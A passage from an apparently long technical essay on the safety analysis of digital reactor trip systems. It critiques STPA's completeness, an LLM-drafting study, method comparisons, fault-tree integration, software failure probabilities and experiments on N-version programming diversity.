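| Over limit | Normal | No hazard | H-1 |
| Normal | Over limit | No hazard | H-1 |
| Over limit | Over limit | No hazard | H-1 |

Four of the 16 answers are hazardous. Together they require that, while the reactor is running, the trip logic must trip it if the pressure or the temperature is over its limit and must not trip it otherwise. If tripping and not tripping had both been hazardous in the same row, no trip logic could have satisfied the requirement, and the designers would have had to change another part of the plant. Thomas also describes ways to automate the analysis, generate software requirements from it, and detect conflicts between safety and other requirements early in development.

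### Where omissions enter

The most secure of the premises is that a control action can be unsafe in only a fixed set of ways. Leveson and Thomas call their four types "provably complete" without giving the proof, but the reasoning for a division's vote also applies to a simple command. The command can only be off when it should be on, or on when it should be off, and bad timing and wrong duration are patterns of these two errors. A command that carries an amount, such as how hard to brake, can also be too weak, too strong or in the wrong direction. Leveson and Thomas treat these as subtypes of giving an unsafe command.

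Covering every case matters more than which type each case is assigned to. In his 2012 report, Thomas counted a command that the process does not follow among the hazardous control actions, while the later handbook puts it under loss scenarios. Song put a trip without cause under wrong timing, but under the handbook it would be a command given when it should not be. Neither choice leaves a case out. But even with a complete set of types, an analyst can leave out a case that belongs under one of them. Song's table has no separate entry for a late trip, even though the hazard includes the words "in the required time", and delays come up only in the later search for causes.

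The list of losses is less reliable, because people choose it. Without L-3, H-2 would disappear, along with half of the table for the trip command, and no constraint would rule out a trip logic that shut down the reactor every hour. Leveson and Thomas offer a partial check, which is that a hazard may be missing if an analyst finds a command that seems unsafe but leads to none of the listed hazards. This works only if someone already suspects the command is harmful.

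The diagram contains a finite list of control actions, but that doesn't show that the diagram matches the plant. The simplified control structure above leaves out the technicians who calibrate the sensors, so the table omits their actions. The analyst may still find miscalibration in the fourth step, as a reason for wrong feedback, and such overlaps between steps are one of the method's strengths. Leveson and Thomas point out that an analyst who mistakes a command for feedback will usually find the same scenario another way.

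If a connection is missing from the diagram, the analyst has no other way to find it. For example, if the four divisions exchange readings over a data link that nobody has drawn, no scenario will cover a bad value that spreads from one division to the other three. Leveson and Thomas also acknowledge that a control structure does not usually show purely physical relationships, such as how close components are or how a fire could spread, so a flood that reaches all four equipment rooms is easier to miss than a bad command. Song expected different people to draw different structures, because they would understand the system differently.

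Choosing the variables needs the most care, since a missing one can make the analysis wrong as well as incomplete. The table of contexts above omits coolant flow. If a pump stops, a trip may be necessary before the pressure or temperature exceeds its limit. Yet the table marks a trip as a hazard whenever both are normal, and a designer who turned that entry into a constraint would forbid a necessary trip. The analyst needs to list only the variables that affect whether the reactor should trip, not every variable that could affect the program. The arrival time of a second reading can cause a missed trip, but it does not affect whether a trip is needed, so "the pressure is over its limit and no trip occurs" already covers that case.

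The loss scenarios are the largest gap. Their four broad classes cover every case, for much the same reason as the types of unsafe command. If the outcome is wrong, either the controller gave a wrong command, based on accurate or inaccurate information, or it gave a right command that did not reach the process intact or did not have its proper effect once it arrived. But each class contains an open-ended number of scenarios. For an aircraft whose brakes stay off because the computer does not register the landing, Leveson and Thomas list wheels that skim over a wet runway, a delay from filtering the speed signal, conflicting signals in a crosswind, and failed sensors or switches, and they end the list with "Etc."

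Song concluded that STPA, like other hazard analysis methods, cannot prove that an analyst has found every hazard and cause. Leveson and Thomas report that STPA found more causes than older methods in every comparison, but this does not show that it found all of them.

Thomas (2024), in *STPA Scenarios New Approach*, describes a way of building scenarios that he says has been tested for eight years. Its aims, as given in Thomas (2025), *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, include a formal structure for each scenario and a way to review the set for completeness and find gaps. A reviewer can use the formal structure to find that an analysis has no scenario for, say, the path from the trip logic to the rods, but not to establish that the scenarios already written for a path are the only ones.

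STPA's results also depend on the analysts. Thomas, Birla and colleagues (2021), in *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC*, introduced about 60 NRC staff to STPA in seminars and workshops. They found that the staff could learn its concepts, and that a small team with varied expertise could reach consistent results. Thomas helped develop STPA, so these favourable findings are not independent, but the NRC participants wrote the part on the remaining uncertainties. They were concerned about cases where the owner of a safety system without diverse channels claims to have found all significant hazards through STPA or a similar method. They lacked criteria for judging the competence of the analysts behind such a claim and the quality of their starting information.

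### The cost, and drafting by language model

Analysing every control action takes time. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a small system with five components and 20 control actions. If each action is unsafe in all four ways, there are 80 unsafe control actions, and if each of those has a scenario in all four classes, there are 320 loss scenarios. At half an hour each, an invented figure, the scenarios alone would take 160 hours.

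The figure of 320 comes from multiplication, and the count from a finished analysis can differ. It can be lower because some combinations are harmless, or higher because one type can produce several unsafe actions. For one trip condition in one channel, Song examined five commands, two that trip the channel and three from the operators. With four types for each command, there were 20 combinations, but Song found only seven distinct unsafe control actions among them.

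The number of contexts grows exponentially, since each new two-valued variable doubles it. Ten such variables give 1,024 contexts, and 2,048 questions for each command. Starting from a coarse control structure keeps these numbers down. Raeisdanaei and colleagues warn of exponential growth, but in their example doubling the number of commands only doubles the work. Leveson and Thomas maintain that STPA costs much less than older methods, which could be true even if its tables are long.

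Much of the work follows a fixed pattern, so it is well suited to automation. Raeisdanaei and colleagues gave OpenAI's language model GPT-4o a diagram of the aircraft braking system from the handbook, lists of losses and hazards, and some worked examples. They asked it for 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios. Annotators familiar with STPA then judged the results.

| Output | Correct and useful | Correct but not useful | Incorrect |
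|---|---|---|---|
| 50 unsafe control actions | 39 | 6 | 5 |
| 50 loss scenarios | 49 | 1 | 0 |

The score for scenarios overstates the model's performance. The prompt included the handbook's example hazards for several systems, so 22 of the 50 scenarios concerned hazards of systems other than the aircraft, such as a satellite that cannot collect scientific data. The annotators marked all 22 as correct and useful. That leaves at most 27 useful scenarios for the aircraft, and some of those, such as structural failure of a wing, have little to do with its brakes. The handbook is also public, so the model may have seen the example in training.

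Earlier studies had weaker results. Raeisdanaei and colleagues report that two of them found about half or fewer of a model's outputs correct, and that another found the results unreliable without human intervention.

None of these figures shows how much the model left out, because Raeisdanaei and colleagues fixed the number of outputs in advance and measured how many were good. To measure omissions, they would have had to compare the outputs with a list of unsafe control actions that experts had agreed on beforehand. Newer models may well produce a higher share of good entries, but missing entries matter more to a safety case.

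A smaller test in the same work is more relevant to omissions. The model had to decide which hazards could lead to which losses in five of the handbook's examples, 75 pairs in all. It found every link in the handbook and proposed nine more, some of which the handbook should have had. In the radiation therapy example, the handbook does not link the hazard that someone other than the patient receives radiation to the loss defined as injury to a patient or anyone else. A model may therefore be useful for checking a finished table for missing links, even if engineers do not trust it to write the table.

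### Constraints and tests, but no probabilities

Engineers can trace the constraints from a finished analysis back to particular losses and use them to write requirements and tests. To test C-1, they could raise the simulated pressure past its limit and measure how long the trip command takes. The contexts suggest variations, such as repeating this with one division out of service. The loss scenarios suggest harsher tests, such as sending two readings almost together, which ordinary tests might never do. The constraints must be precise enough to test. Testers cannot use C-1 until someone replaces X with a number, and NRC staff said that they lacked consistent criteria for judging whether requirements were good enough to derive tests from.

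STPA does not produce probabilities, and its developers regard this as a virtue. Leveson and Thomas say that nobody can know how likely a hazard is before the design exists, or even afterwards if the system depends heavily on software. On real projects, they have seen teams dismiss hazards as extremely unlikely even though STPA had found reasonable ways for them to occur. Thomas argued in 2012 that engineers should simply fix known software errors, and that a probability for an unknown error only expresses ignorance, so the effort is better spent looking for it.

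This is a good reason not to guess, but probability still has a meaning for software. Whether the shared trip program contains the fault is not random, but the demands on the system vary, and the fault, if present, blocks the trip on some fraction of them. That fraction is a fact about the program and its surroundings, whether or not anyone knows of the fault. Thomas and colleagues accept that regulators ask what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what would follow. They say STPA identifies what can go wrong and can inform an estimate of likelihood. For the trip system, it can show that a missed trip is possible and suggest where to look for the cause, but it cannot distinguish a program that misses one trip in 10,000 from one that misses one in a million.

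## What comparisons of STPA with older methods found

Leveson and Thomas report that STPA always finds more causes than older methods. To test this fairly, an experimenter would give equally skilled analysts the same documents and the same amount of time, then count what each method found and what it missed. The misses are hard to count because nobody has a complete list of causes to check against.

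### EPRI's comparison of six methods

EPRI made its comparison because plants had trouble with digital equipment that had passed an FMEA. Some investigations found a failure mode that the FMEA analysts had missed or misunderstood. In other cases, every component had worked as intended but the system had still done the wrong thing.

EPRI published its comparison in 2013 as *Hazard Analysis Methods for Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems*. Ray Torok, who managed the project, presented it that September to a committee that advises the NRC. The NRC's transcript of the meeting, *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2013), records how his team rated six methods.

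| Method | Direction of analysis | Looks beyond failures | Considers the whole plant from the start | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional FMEA | Top-down | Rarely | Yes | Established in the car industry |
| Design FMEA | Bottom-up | Rarely | No | Established, and the usual choice for digital upgrades at nuclear plants |
| Fault tree | Top-down | Rarely | Yes | Established |
| HAZOP | Either | Yes | Yes | Established in the chemical industry |
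| STPA | Top-down | Yes | Yes | New |
| Purpose graph analysis | "Inside out" | Yes | Yes | New, and furthest from practical use in nuclear plants |

Design FMEA works component by component, while functional FMEA starts from high-level effects and looks for their causes. Torok illustrated the weakness of design FMEA with a check valve. An engineer who knows every way the valve can fail still cannot predict what a failure will do to the plant without knowing where the valve is and what it is for.

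Torok called the ratings somewhat qualitative and said his own team did not always agree on them. The ratings describe what each method is designed to find, which it can still miss in practice.

EPRI's team included a specialist in fault trees and John Thomas, who had worked on STPA with Leveson as a graduate student and had just finished a doctorate on hazard analysis. In their 2021 investigation for the NRC, Thomas and colleagues cite EPRI's report as research independent of STPA's developers, but his part in it makes that independence doubtful.

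Dennis Bley, a committee member, and Myron Hecht, a consultant to the committee, also disagreed at the meeting about what a hazard analysis is for. Bley had gone through piles of FMEAs of redundant systems and had yet to see anything especially useful in them, because most of the failures they listed had only local effects. Hecht replied that a dull result was reassuring, since it showed that the system could detect component failures and recover from them. Bley doubted that thousands of entries gave that assurance. If Hecht is right, a comparison that counts only newly discovered hazards leaves out one of the main benefits of FMEA.

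EPRI's team favoured combining methods over choosing a single best one. They would use a top-down analysis to pick out the component failures worth studying in detail. Torok guessed that this might cut a 1,000-page FMEA to 100 pages.

### Students and a collision avoidance system

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques for Safety-Critical Software*, came closer to a fair test. They had 21 students apply fault trees, FMEA and STPA to three systems: a train door controller, anti-lock brakes and a traffic collision avoidance system. The students rated no method as significantly easier to understand or use. They identified more software safety requirements with STPA but took longer, so part of the advantage may come from the extra time. The students were also new to all three methods, and engineers who have used FMEA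 for 20 years may get different results.

In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA Safety Analysis Methods*, Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2019) compared an FMEA and an STPA of a car system that warns of a collision ahead and brakes to avoid it. They concluded that the two methods gave similar results, which does not fit the claim that STPA always does better. However, the study covered only one system, and a case study of this kind cannot separate the effect of the method from the skill of the people using it.

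### Flaws that the original teams missed

The NRC exercises of August 2021 used real nuclear industry systems. Each system had flaws that professional teams using older methods had overlooked or considered only superficially, and that had later led to one or more real events. Thomas and colleagues gave NRC staff a general description of each system and asked them to apply STPA, without telling them that the system had known flaws or a history of trouble.

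Participants worked alone on one system during the seminars. In the workshops, the organisers randomly assigned them to groups of two to eight to work on two more systems. The groups learned what had gone wrong only after they had handed in their results. Thomas and colleagues report that every group identified real flaws and that groups of about four or more were the most consistent.

This is good evidence that people with little training in STPA can use it to find serious flaws. The participants ranged from summer hires to staff with more than 20 years of experience, and the sessions were much shorter than the 80-hour course that Thomas and colleagues describe as extensive training. Withholding each system's history also kept the participants from working backwards from a known accident.

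The exercises are much weaker as a comparison. No group analysed the same descriptions with FMEA or a fault tree, so nobody knows whether a fresh team using an older method would have found the same flaws. The participants didn't know that flaws existed, but they had instructions to look for some, and an STPA expert was available to answer questions about the procedure.

The choice of systems also favours STPA. Suppose that a set of systems has 100 flaws, and that STPA and an older method each independently find 80. The older method misses 20, and STPA finds 16 of those. An experimenter who tests STPA only on those 20 flaws will report that it found 80 per cent of them and the older method found none. Yet the two methods are equally good, and a test on the 20 flaws that STPA missed would give the opposite result.

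Thomas and colleagues also don't report how many flaws were found, how many were missed, or how many findings were mistaken. The number of mistaken findings matters because a group that lists several hundred possible problems is likely to include the real one, and a design team would have to pick it out without knowing the answer. In the survey, the participants agreed unanimously that STPA would produce insights into nuclear systems that the NRC's current processes do not. They formed this opinion after a course in STPA, with no matching course in a rival method.

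### Estimating what every team missed

Analysts can estimate how much they have missed by having two teams work separately and comparing their lists. Ecologists use the same calculation, called capture-recapture, to estimate the size of an animal population. They catch, mark and release some animals, then count how many in a second catch are marked.

Suppose that team A finds 40 hazardous scenarios in a system, team B finds 30, and 24 are on both lists. Team B has found 24 of team A's 40, or 60 per cent. If it found the same share of all the scenarios that exist, its 30 are 60 per cent of the total, which must be 50. In general,

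N = (A × B) / M = (40 × 30) / 24 = 50

where M is the number on both lists. Together the teams have found 40 + 30 − 24 = 46 different scenarios, so the estimate is that they missed four.

Even under ideal conditions the estimate is rough. With numbers this small, the usual formula gives a standard error of nearly three, so the number missed could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about nine.

The more serious problem is the assumption that team B is as likely to find a scenario that team A missed as one that team A found. If both STPA teams work from the same drawings, and those drawings leave out a data link between the divisions, neither team will find the scenarios that depend on it. Suppose there are 20 such scenarios in addition to the 50. The two lists do not change, so the estimate is still 50 scenarios with four missed, when there are actually 70 with 24 missed.

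The estimate can be too low even if nothing is completely hidden. Suppose a system has 40 easy scenarios, each of which a team has a 90 per cent chance of finding, and 40 hard ones, each with a 10 per cent chance. The teams do not influence each other at all. On average:

| | Easy scenarios | Hard scenarios | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Found by each team | 36 | 4 | 40 |
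| Found by both teams | 32.4 | 0.4 | 32.8 |
| Found by at least one team | 39.6 | 7.6 | 47.2 |

The formula gives (40 × 40) / 32.8, or about 49 scenarios, which suggests that the teams have missed fewer than two, when they have actually missed almost 33. Most of the scenarios on both lists are easy ones, so the lists overlap heavily even though the teams have found only a fifth of the hard ones.

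Teams that use different methods can produce the opposite error. If one uses FMEA and finds mostly broken components, while the other uses STPA and finds mostly bad commands, their lists will overlap little. With six shared scenarios instead of 24, the formula gives a total of 200, which may be far too high. The result also depends on what counts as the same scenario. A reviewer who treats "wrong pressure reading" as one scenario will find more overlap than one who counts a miscalibrated sensor and a frozen sensor separately.

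For these reasons the calculation cannot give an upper bound on what remains unknown, but it is useful as a warning. If two competent teams using the same method produce lists with little in common, neither list is close to complete. Several groups analysed the same systems in the NRC workshops, so a future exercise of this kind could publish the overlap between groups with little extra work. However, groups that consult the same expert would not be fully independent.

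### STPA results inside a fault tree

EPRI's interest in combining methods led to HAZCADS (Hazards and Consequences Analysis for Digital Systems), which joins STPA to fault trees. Williams and Clark (2019), in *Using Systems Theoretic Perspectives for Risk-Informed Cyber Hazard Analysis in Nuclear Power*, describe a version that Sandia National Laboratories developed with EPRI's support. They were mainly concerned with sabotage through computer networks, but the method treats a bad command the same way whether an attacker or a programming mistake causes it.

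HAZCADS has six steps:

1. The analysts collect the plant's design documents and data on its hazards.
2. They draw a control structure that combines the piping diagrams with the layout of the digital network. Plants usually keep these as separate drawings.
3. They use STPA to identify hazardous control actions, which are the same as unsafe control actions.
4. They draw an ordinary fault tree for the system, either after the STPA work or alongside it.
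5. They insert the hazardous control actions into the tree as "undeveloped events", meaning events whose causes they have yet to work out.
6. They solve the tree and sort the resulting cut sets by whether they contain hardware failures, hazardous control actions or both.

Williams and Clark tried this on an invented but realistic system that pumps water to two steam generators to remove heat from a reactor. Either steam generator can remove enough heat by itself, so the top event requires losing both. The ordinary fault tree had 36 cut sets, and the combined tree had 256.

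| Contents of the cut set | Number |
|---|---|
| Hardware failures only | 36 |
| Hardware failures and hazardous control actions | 120 |
| Hazardous control actions only | 100 |

The sevenfold increase makes the improvement look larger than it is. The numbers are what one would expect if each steam generator could be lost through any of six hardware failures or ten hazardous control actions. Pairing one cause from each side gives

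(6 + 10)² = 6² + 2 × 6 × 10 + 10² = 36 + 120 + 100 = 256

On this reading, STPA added ten causes to the six on each side, and the number of cut sets grew much faster because each cause on one side pairs with each cause on the other. The additions still matter, because 100 of the cut sets involve no broken hardware and an analyst who considers only hardware failures would miss them.

Williams and Clark found that eight of the system's 18 digital components appeared in none of the cut sets, and suggested that plants could concentrate their security resources on the other ten. That conclusion covers only one hazard, the loss of this water supply, and holds only if the control structure shows every connection. A component that cannot stop the water in this model might still cause an unnecessary trip or give an attacker a route to one of those ten.

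They did not assign probabilities to the cut sets. If their tree has the structure suggested above, it also treats the loss of each steam generator as a separate event. A fault in a program that controls both sides would need its own branch, as fault S did in the tree for the four-division trip system.

### Branches for shared software failures

Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory added such branches systematically. *Redundancy-guided System-theoretic Hazard and Reliability Analysis of Safety-related Digital Instrumentation and Control* (Bao, Shorthill and Zhang, 2020) presents a method called RESHA and applies it to a reactor trip system with four divisions.

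The analysts start with a detailed hardware diagram and draw a fault tree containing only hardware failures. They then draw the STPA control structure in layers that follow the system's redundancy, from whole divisions down to single processors, and insert the unsafe control actions into the tree beside the matching hardware failures. Where several identical modules can give the same unsafe command, they add an event in which all of them do so together. They solve the tree for its minimal cut sets, paying most attention to single events that defeat the whole system. Finally, they look for the causes of those events and ways to remove them.

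The unsafe commands that matter for a failure to trip are those that never come and those that come too late. Bao and colleagues leave out commands that stop too soon because they assume that a trip command is not a continuous action. That is reasonable if the first signal is enough to release the rods in the actual equipment.

In their example, a main protection system with four divisions shuts down the reactor. A differently designed automatic system backs it up, and operators can also shut down the reactor by hand from either of two control rooms. Bao and colleagues solved the tree with and without these backups.

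| Parts of the system in the model | Single events that prevent a trip | Pairs | Sets of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main protection system alone | 13 | 1,203 | 15,283 |
| Main system and automatic backup | 0 | 52 | 9,532 |
| Main system, automatic backup and manual trips | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With every backup in the model, at least four events have to coincide, and there are 468 such combinations. Without the backups, any one of 13 events is enough. Five are shared hardware failures and eight are shared software failures, one for each pairing of the four kinds of processor with the two types of unsafe command.

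RESHA therefore adds a branch for the fault S to the tree without requiring the analyst to imagine two pressure readings arriving together. The analyst needs to know only that the divisions use identical processors and that each processor can fail to give its command. Classifying failures by their effects gives the same kind of completeness.

However, the branches for shared failures follow from Bao and colleagues' assumption that all modules with the same function were identical, not from a discovery about the program. The rule would also miss software shared by modules with different functions. For example, if the main system and its backup used the same operating system, the tree would have no event in which that operating system made both fail, and the zeros in the table would be wrong.

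A second example shows that some shared weaknesses can be found without STPA. In a system that starts emergency equipment, such as cooling pumps, the main system and its backups all sent their commands through one type of interface module. The hardware-only fault tree had already identified the only single event that could defeat the complete system, a shared hardware failure of those modules.

### Where the software probabilities come from

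Bao and colleagues developed a second method, BAHAMAS, to quantify the new branches. It estimates the probability of a software failure from human error rates and past operation. They demonstrated it on one of the eight shared software failures, in which the processors that compare plant readings with their limits all fail to signal a trip.

BAHAMAS assumes that every software failure results from a human mistake during development. To estimate how likely such mistakes are, Bao and colleagues divided development into tasks, such as defining the program's purpose and interfaces, and took error rates from a long-established technique for predicting human error in nuclear plants. They used these rates to estimate the probability that the finished program contains a fault, and used data from other nuclear safety software to relate that probability to failures in operation.

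| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability of typical safety software, per demand | 2.04 × 10⁻⁴ | No failures in 4,457 demands, combined with an assumed starting distribution |
| Probability that typical software contains a fault | 1.03 × 10⁻² | Human error rates |
| Factor that converts faults into failures | 0.0198 | First value divided by the second |
| Probability that this program contains a fault | 9.43 × 10⁻³ | Human error rates |
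| Failure probability of this program, per demand | 1.87 × 10⁻⁴ | Previous two values multiplied |
| Probability that all the processors fail together | 9.34 × 10⁻⁶ | Assumed beta factor of 0.05 |

The human error analysis has little effect on the result. Bao and colleagues had no specific program to examine, so they assumed one developed to the same quality as typical software. The two fault probabilities are therefore nearly equal, and dividing the typical failure probability by one and multiplying it by the other changes it by only 8 per cent.

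This cancellation also makes it hard to see how optimistic the fault probabilities are. They imply that about 99 per cent of such programs contain no fault. According to the NRC transcript, Charles Brown, who chaired the 2013 meeting and had overseen equipment for naval reactors, said there that he had never seen delivered code without errors, however much it had been tested. If every program contained a fault, both probabilities would be 1, and the method would still give a failure probability of 2.04 × 10⁻⁴.

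The estimate therefore depends mainly on the 4,457 demands and the assumed starting distribution. The demands come from other safety systems around the world, not from the program being assessed. They are also too few to show that software is as good as the estimate, let alone better. A program that fails once in 10,000 demands has a 64 per cent chance of getting through 4,457 of them without a failure, and one that fails once in a million has a chance of more than 99 per cent. Bao and colleagues centred the starting distribution on a design target, not a measurement. They chose 10⁻⁴ because an international standard sets that figure as the limit for its highest safety level.

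Bao and colleagues think their result is probably too high for a single processor, because the operating record covers whole systems. They also acknowledge that the method still needs verification and a proper treatment of uncertainty. Their example also leaves out wrong trip limits. Each of 11 limits could be correct, too high or too low, which gives 3¹¹, or 177,147, combinations. They judged that the reactor would fail to trip only if all the limits were wrong in a very particular way.

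The weakest step is the last, because a beta factor of 0.05 treats only one software failure in 20 as shared. Bao and colleagues assume that all the processors run identical software, so a software fault that blocks a trip in one will usually block it in the others, unless their readings or timing differ enough to prevent this. They took the value of 0.05 from a range that previous work had given for well-engineered safety systems. It may be sensible for worn bearings or loose connections, since one part can break while the others still work.

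With a beta factor of 1, the probability that all the processors fail together is the full 1.87 × 10⁻⁴, 20 times the published figure. The operating record behind the estimate contains no failures, so it cannot show which beta factor is right.

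## How much protection diverse channels give

Designers can make a shared software fault less dangerous by giving a second channel a different program, or no program at all. If two channels monitor the same reactor and either can trip it, a trip fails only when both channels fail on the same demand. Nobody needs to know what the faults are, because a channel that handles a demand correctly makes up for any fault in the other, including one that nobody has imagined. The amount of protection depends on how rarely both fail on the same demand.

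Much of the research on diversity has been about whether engineers may multiply the channels' failure probabilities, as they would for independent parts.

### Six kinds of diversity

In *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems*, written for the NRC, Preckshot (1994) distinguishes six kinds of diversity and ranks the forms of each by their effect.

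| Kind | What differs | Strongest form | Weakest form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | The approach to the problem | Different technologies, such as analogue and digital | A different arrangement of components |
| Equipment | The hardware | Different makers and fundamentally different designs | Different versions of one design |
| Functional | The physical action | Different mechanisms, such as inserting rods and injecting boron | A different response time |
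| Human | The people | Different companies | Different testers or installers |
| Signal | The measurement | Different quantities, sensed through different physical effects | The same quantity, with a second set of similar sensors |
| Software | The program | Different algorithms, logic and structure | A different programming language |

These rankings are engineering judgements, not measurements, and Preckshot warns that channels can be more alike than they look. Two manufacturers may use the same chips or sell the same circuit board under different names, and separately written programs may share an operating system. A different processor design helps partly because it forces developers to use different compilers and other support software. Hiring a second company makes shared mistakes less likely, but a company new to nuclear protection systems may make basic mistakes that an experienced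 one would avoid.

Preckshot would readily accept an analogue channel as diverse from a digital one. For two digital channels, he wants computers of different design from different makers, and either some software diversity or some functional and signal diversity. The channels must also be physically and electrically separate, because he assumes interdependent channels will fail together however different they are.

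None of this shows how often two diverse channels fail together. For software, Preckshot described the data as very sparse and cited a single experiment.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

John Knight ran that experiment with Nancy Leveson, who later developed STPA. They tested an assumption behind N-version programming, in which separate teams each write a version of the same program and a voter takes the majority answer. Supporters had assumed that versions written independently would fail independently.

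In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) gave the same specification to students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, and told them not to discuss the work with one another. The students wrote 27 programs to read radar echoes and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Knight and Leveson accepted a program only after it passed 200 random test cases, and they used a different 200 for each program so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them.

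Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million random inputs. For each input, they compared each program's 241 results with those of a 28th program, which had already gone through several million tests. They counted any discrepancy as a failure. They estimated that a million unusual radar events would correspond to about 20 years of operation.

Six of the programs never failed, and the average program failed on 0.07 per cent of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced about 127 such inputs. The actual number was about 100 standard deviations higher, so Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis of independence.

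Their counts also show that diversity helped. A single program failed on an average of 702 inputs in a million. Across all 351 possible pairs, both programs failed together on an average of 13 in a million. If either program could have done the job alone, a pair would have failed about 54 times less often than a single program. If the programs had failed independently, a pair would have failed about 1,900 times less often.

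The average hides large differences between pairs. Version 7 failed on only 71 inputs, but version 12 also failed on all of them, so adding it as a backup would have prevented none of those failures. Version 22 was the least reliable program in the experiment, with 9,656 failures, but it never failed on the same input as version 7, so as a backup it would have covered all 71.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. Part of the task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. More than one programmer checked whether the angle at one of the points was zero and forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds its results. The students had not copied from one another, and the common faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed all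 involved programs from both universities.

### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles, and three of his former students criticised the experiment for several years. Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, almost five years after first presenting the results.

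The critics blamed a casual development process and argued that better discipline would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs were more reliable than those in the earlier UCLA experiments with published failure rates. They also pointed to a later NASA experiment, whose team included one of the critics, John Kelly. That experiment used methods close to those the critics recommended and again found that failures were not independent.

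| Experiment | Versions | Test inputs | Average failure rate of one version | Average failure rate of three versions with a vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly (UCLA) | 18 | 100 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Knight and Leveson | 27 | 1,000,000 | 0.0007 | 0.00004 |
| NASA | 20 | 921,000 | 0.006 | 0.0002 |

Kelly may have chosen especially difficult inputs, so his rates may not be comparable with the others. The NASA result is the stronger part of the reply because it came from different programs and a more controlled process.

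Avizienis and his colleagues also cited a UCLA study of six flight control programs, in which only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical. But a voter compares the programs' outputs, and Knight and Leveson had found that programs could fail on the same input because of seemingly unrelated faults, sometimes in quite different parts of the code. The UCLA researchers had not published the failure counts needed to test whether the programs failed independently.

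The critics thought a six-page specification left too little room for diversity, and preferred their own 64-page one. Knight and Leveson replied that the longer document made the programs more alike by prescribing algorithms, variables and data structures. A short specification that states only what the program must do leaves more of the design to each team.

Another disagreement was about what counts as a failure. One critic argued that a voting system gives a wrong result only if a majority of its versions make similar errors, since otherwise the voter detects the disagreement. Knight and Leveson answered that a system that produces no result has also failed. Which view is right depends on the application. Swedish railways ran two different signalling programs and safely turned the lights red if they disagreed. A reactor can also shut down, but an aircraft in flight may have no equally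 safe way to stop. Even where disagreement leads to a safe state, two programs that both wrongly report normal conditions will not disagree, so the comparison will not trigger that state.

Knight and Leveson concluded only that independence did not hold for their problem. They did not claim that N-version programming never works, and their own data show a considerable benefit. They were mainly concerned about people using N-version programming to justify extremely low failure rates, such as the 10⁻⁹ per hour expected of critical aircraft systems. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at such low rates.

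### Why separate teams fail on the same demands

Teams that have no contact with each other can still produce programs that fail together. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) used a simple model to show why.

Teams given the same specification could write many different programs. For each demand x, let θ(x) be the fraction of these possible programs that fail on x. If a tenth of them fail on x, then θ(x) = 0.1. The average of θ over all demands, E(θ), is the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on a randomly chosen demand.

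Now choose two programs independently. On a particular demand x, each fails with probability θ(x), and the choice of one program has no effect on the choice of the other, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the demands gives

P(both fail) = E(θ²) = (E θ)² + Var(θ)

The second step follows from the definition of variance. The term (E θ)² is what independence would give. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if all demands that arise are equally difficult. If some are harder than others, the two programs fail together more often, on average, than they would if their failures were independent.

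Suppose, for illustration, that 1 per cent of demands have θ = 0.1 and the rest have θ = 0. Each program fails on 0.01 × 0.1, or 10⁻³, of demands. Both fail on 0.01 × 0.1², or 10⁻⁴, of demands, a hundred times the 10⁻⁶ expected if their failures were independent. If the first program has failed, the demand must be one of the hard ones, and the second program fails on one in ten of those.

The next table keeps the failure probability of a single program at 10⁻³ and changes only how concentrated the difficulty is.

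| Share of demands that are hard | θ on those demands | One program fails | Both programs fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.001 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ |
| 10% | 0.01 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁵ |
| 1% | 0.1 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.1% | 1 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ |

In the last row, every team makes the same mistake, so the second program adds no protection. As with the four divisions, testing each program separately would not show which row applies.

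Adding versions reduces the probability of failure less than it would if versions failed independently. For one plausible but invented distribution of difficulty, Eckhardt and Lee calculated that a majority vote would need 17 versions to bring the failure probability below 10⁻⁹. A designer who assumed independence would have expected five to be enough. Majority voting increases the probability of failure on demands that more than half of all programs fail. If θ = 0.6, a single program fails with probability 0.6, but a majority vote of three fails with probability 0.648 and a majority vote of five with probability 0.683.

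The formula gives an average over all the pairs teams might have written. A plant has only one pair, which may be as good as versions 7 and 22 or as bad as versions 7 and 12.

### Forcing the channels to differ

Eckhardt and Lee assume that both programs come from the same population, so the same demands are hard for both. Littlewood and Miller removed this assumption in 1989, as van der Meulen (2008) explains in *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity*. If the two teams have to use different methods, A and B, each method has its own difficulty function, and the result becomes

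P(both fail) = E(θ_A θ_B) = E(θ_A) E(θ_B) + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. This happens if the demands that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, and both methods then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

To continue the example, suppose 1 per cent of demands are hard for each method, with θ = 0.1 on those demands and zero elsewhere. The result then depends on how many hard demands the methods share.

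| Share of A's hard demands that are also hard for B | Covariance | Both programs fail |
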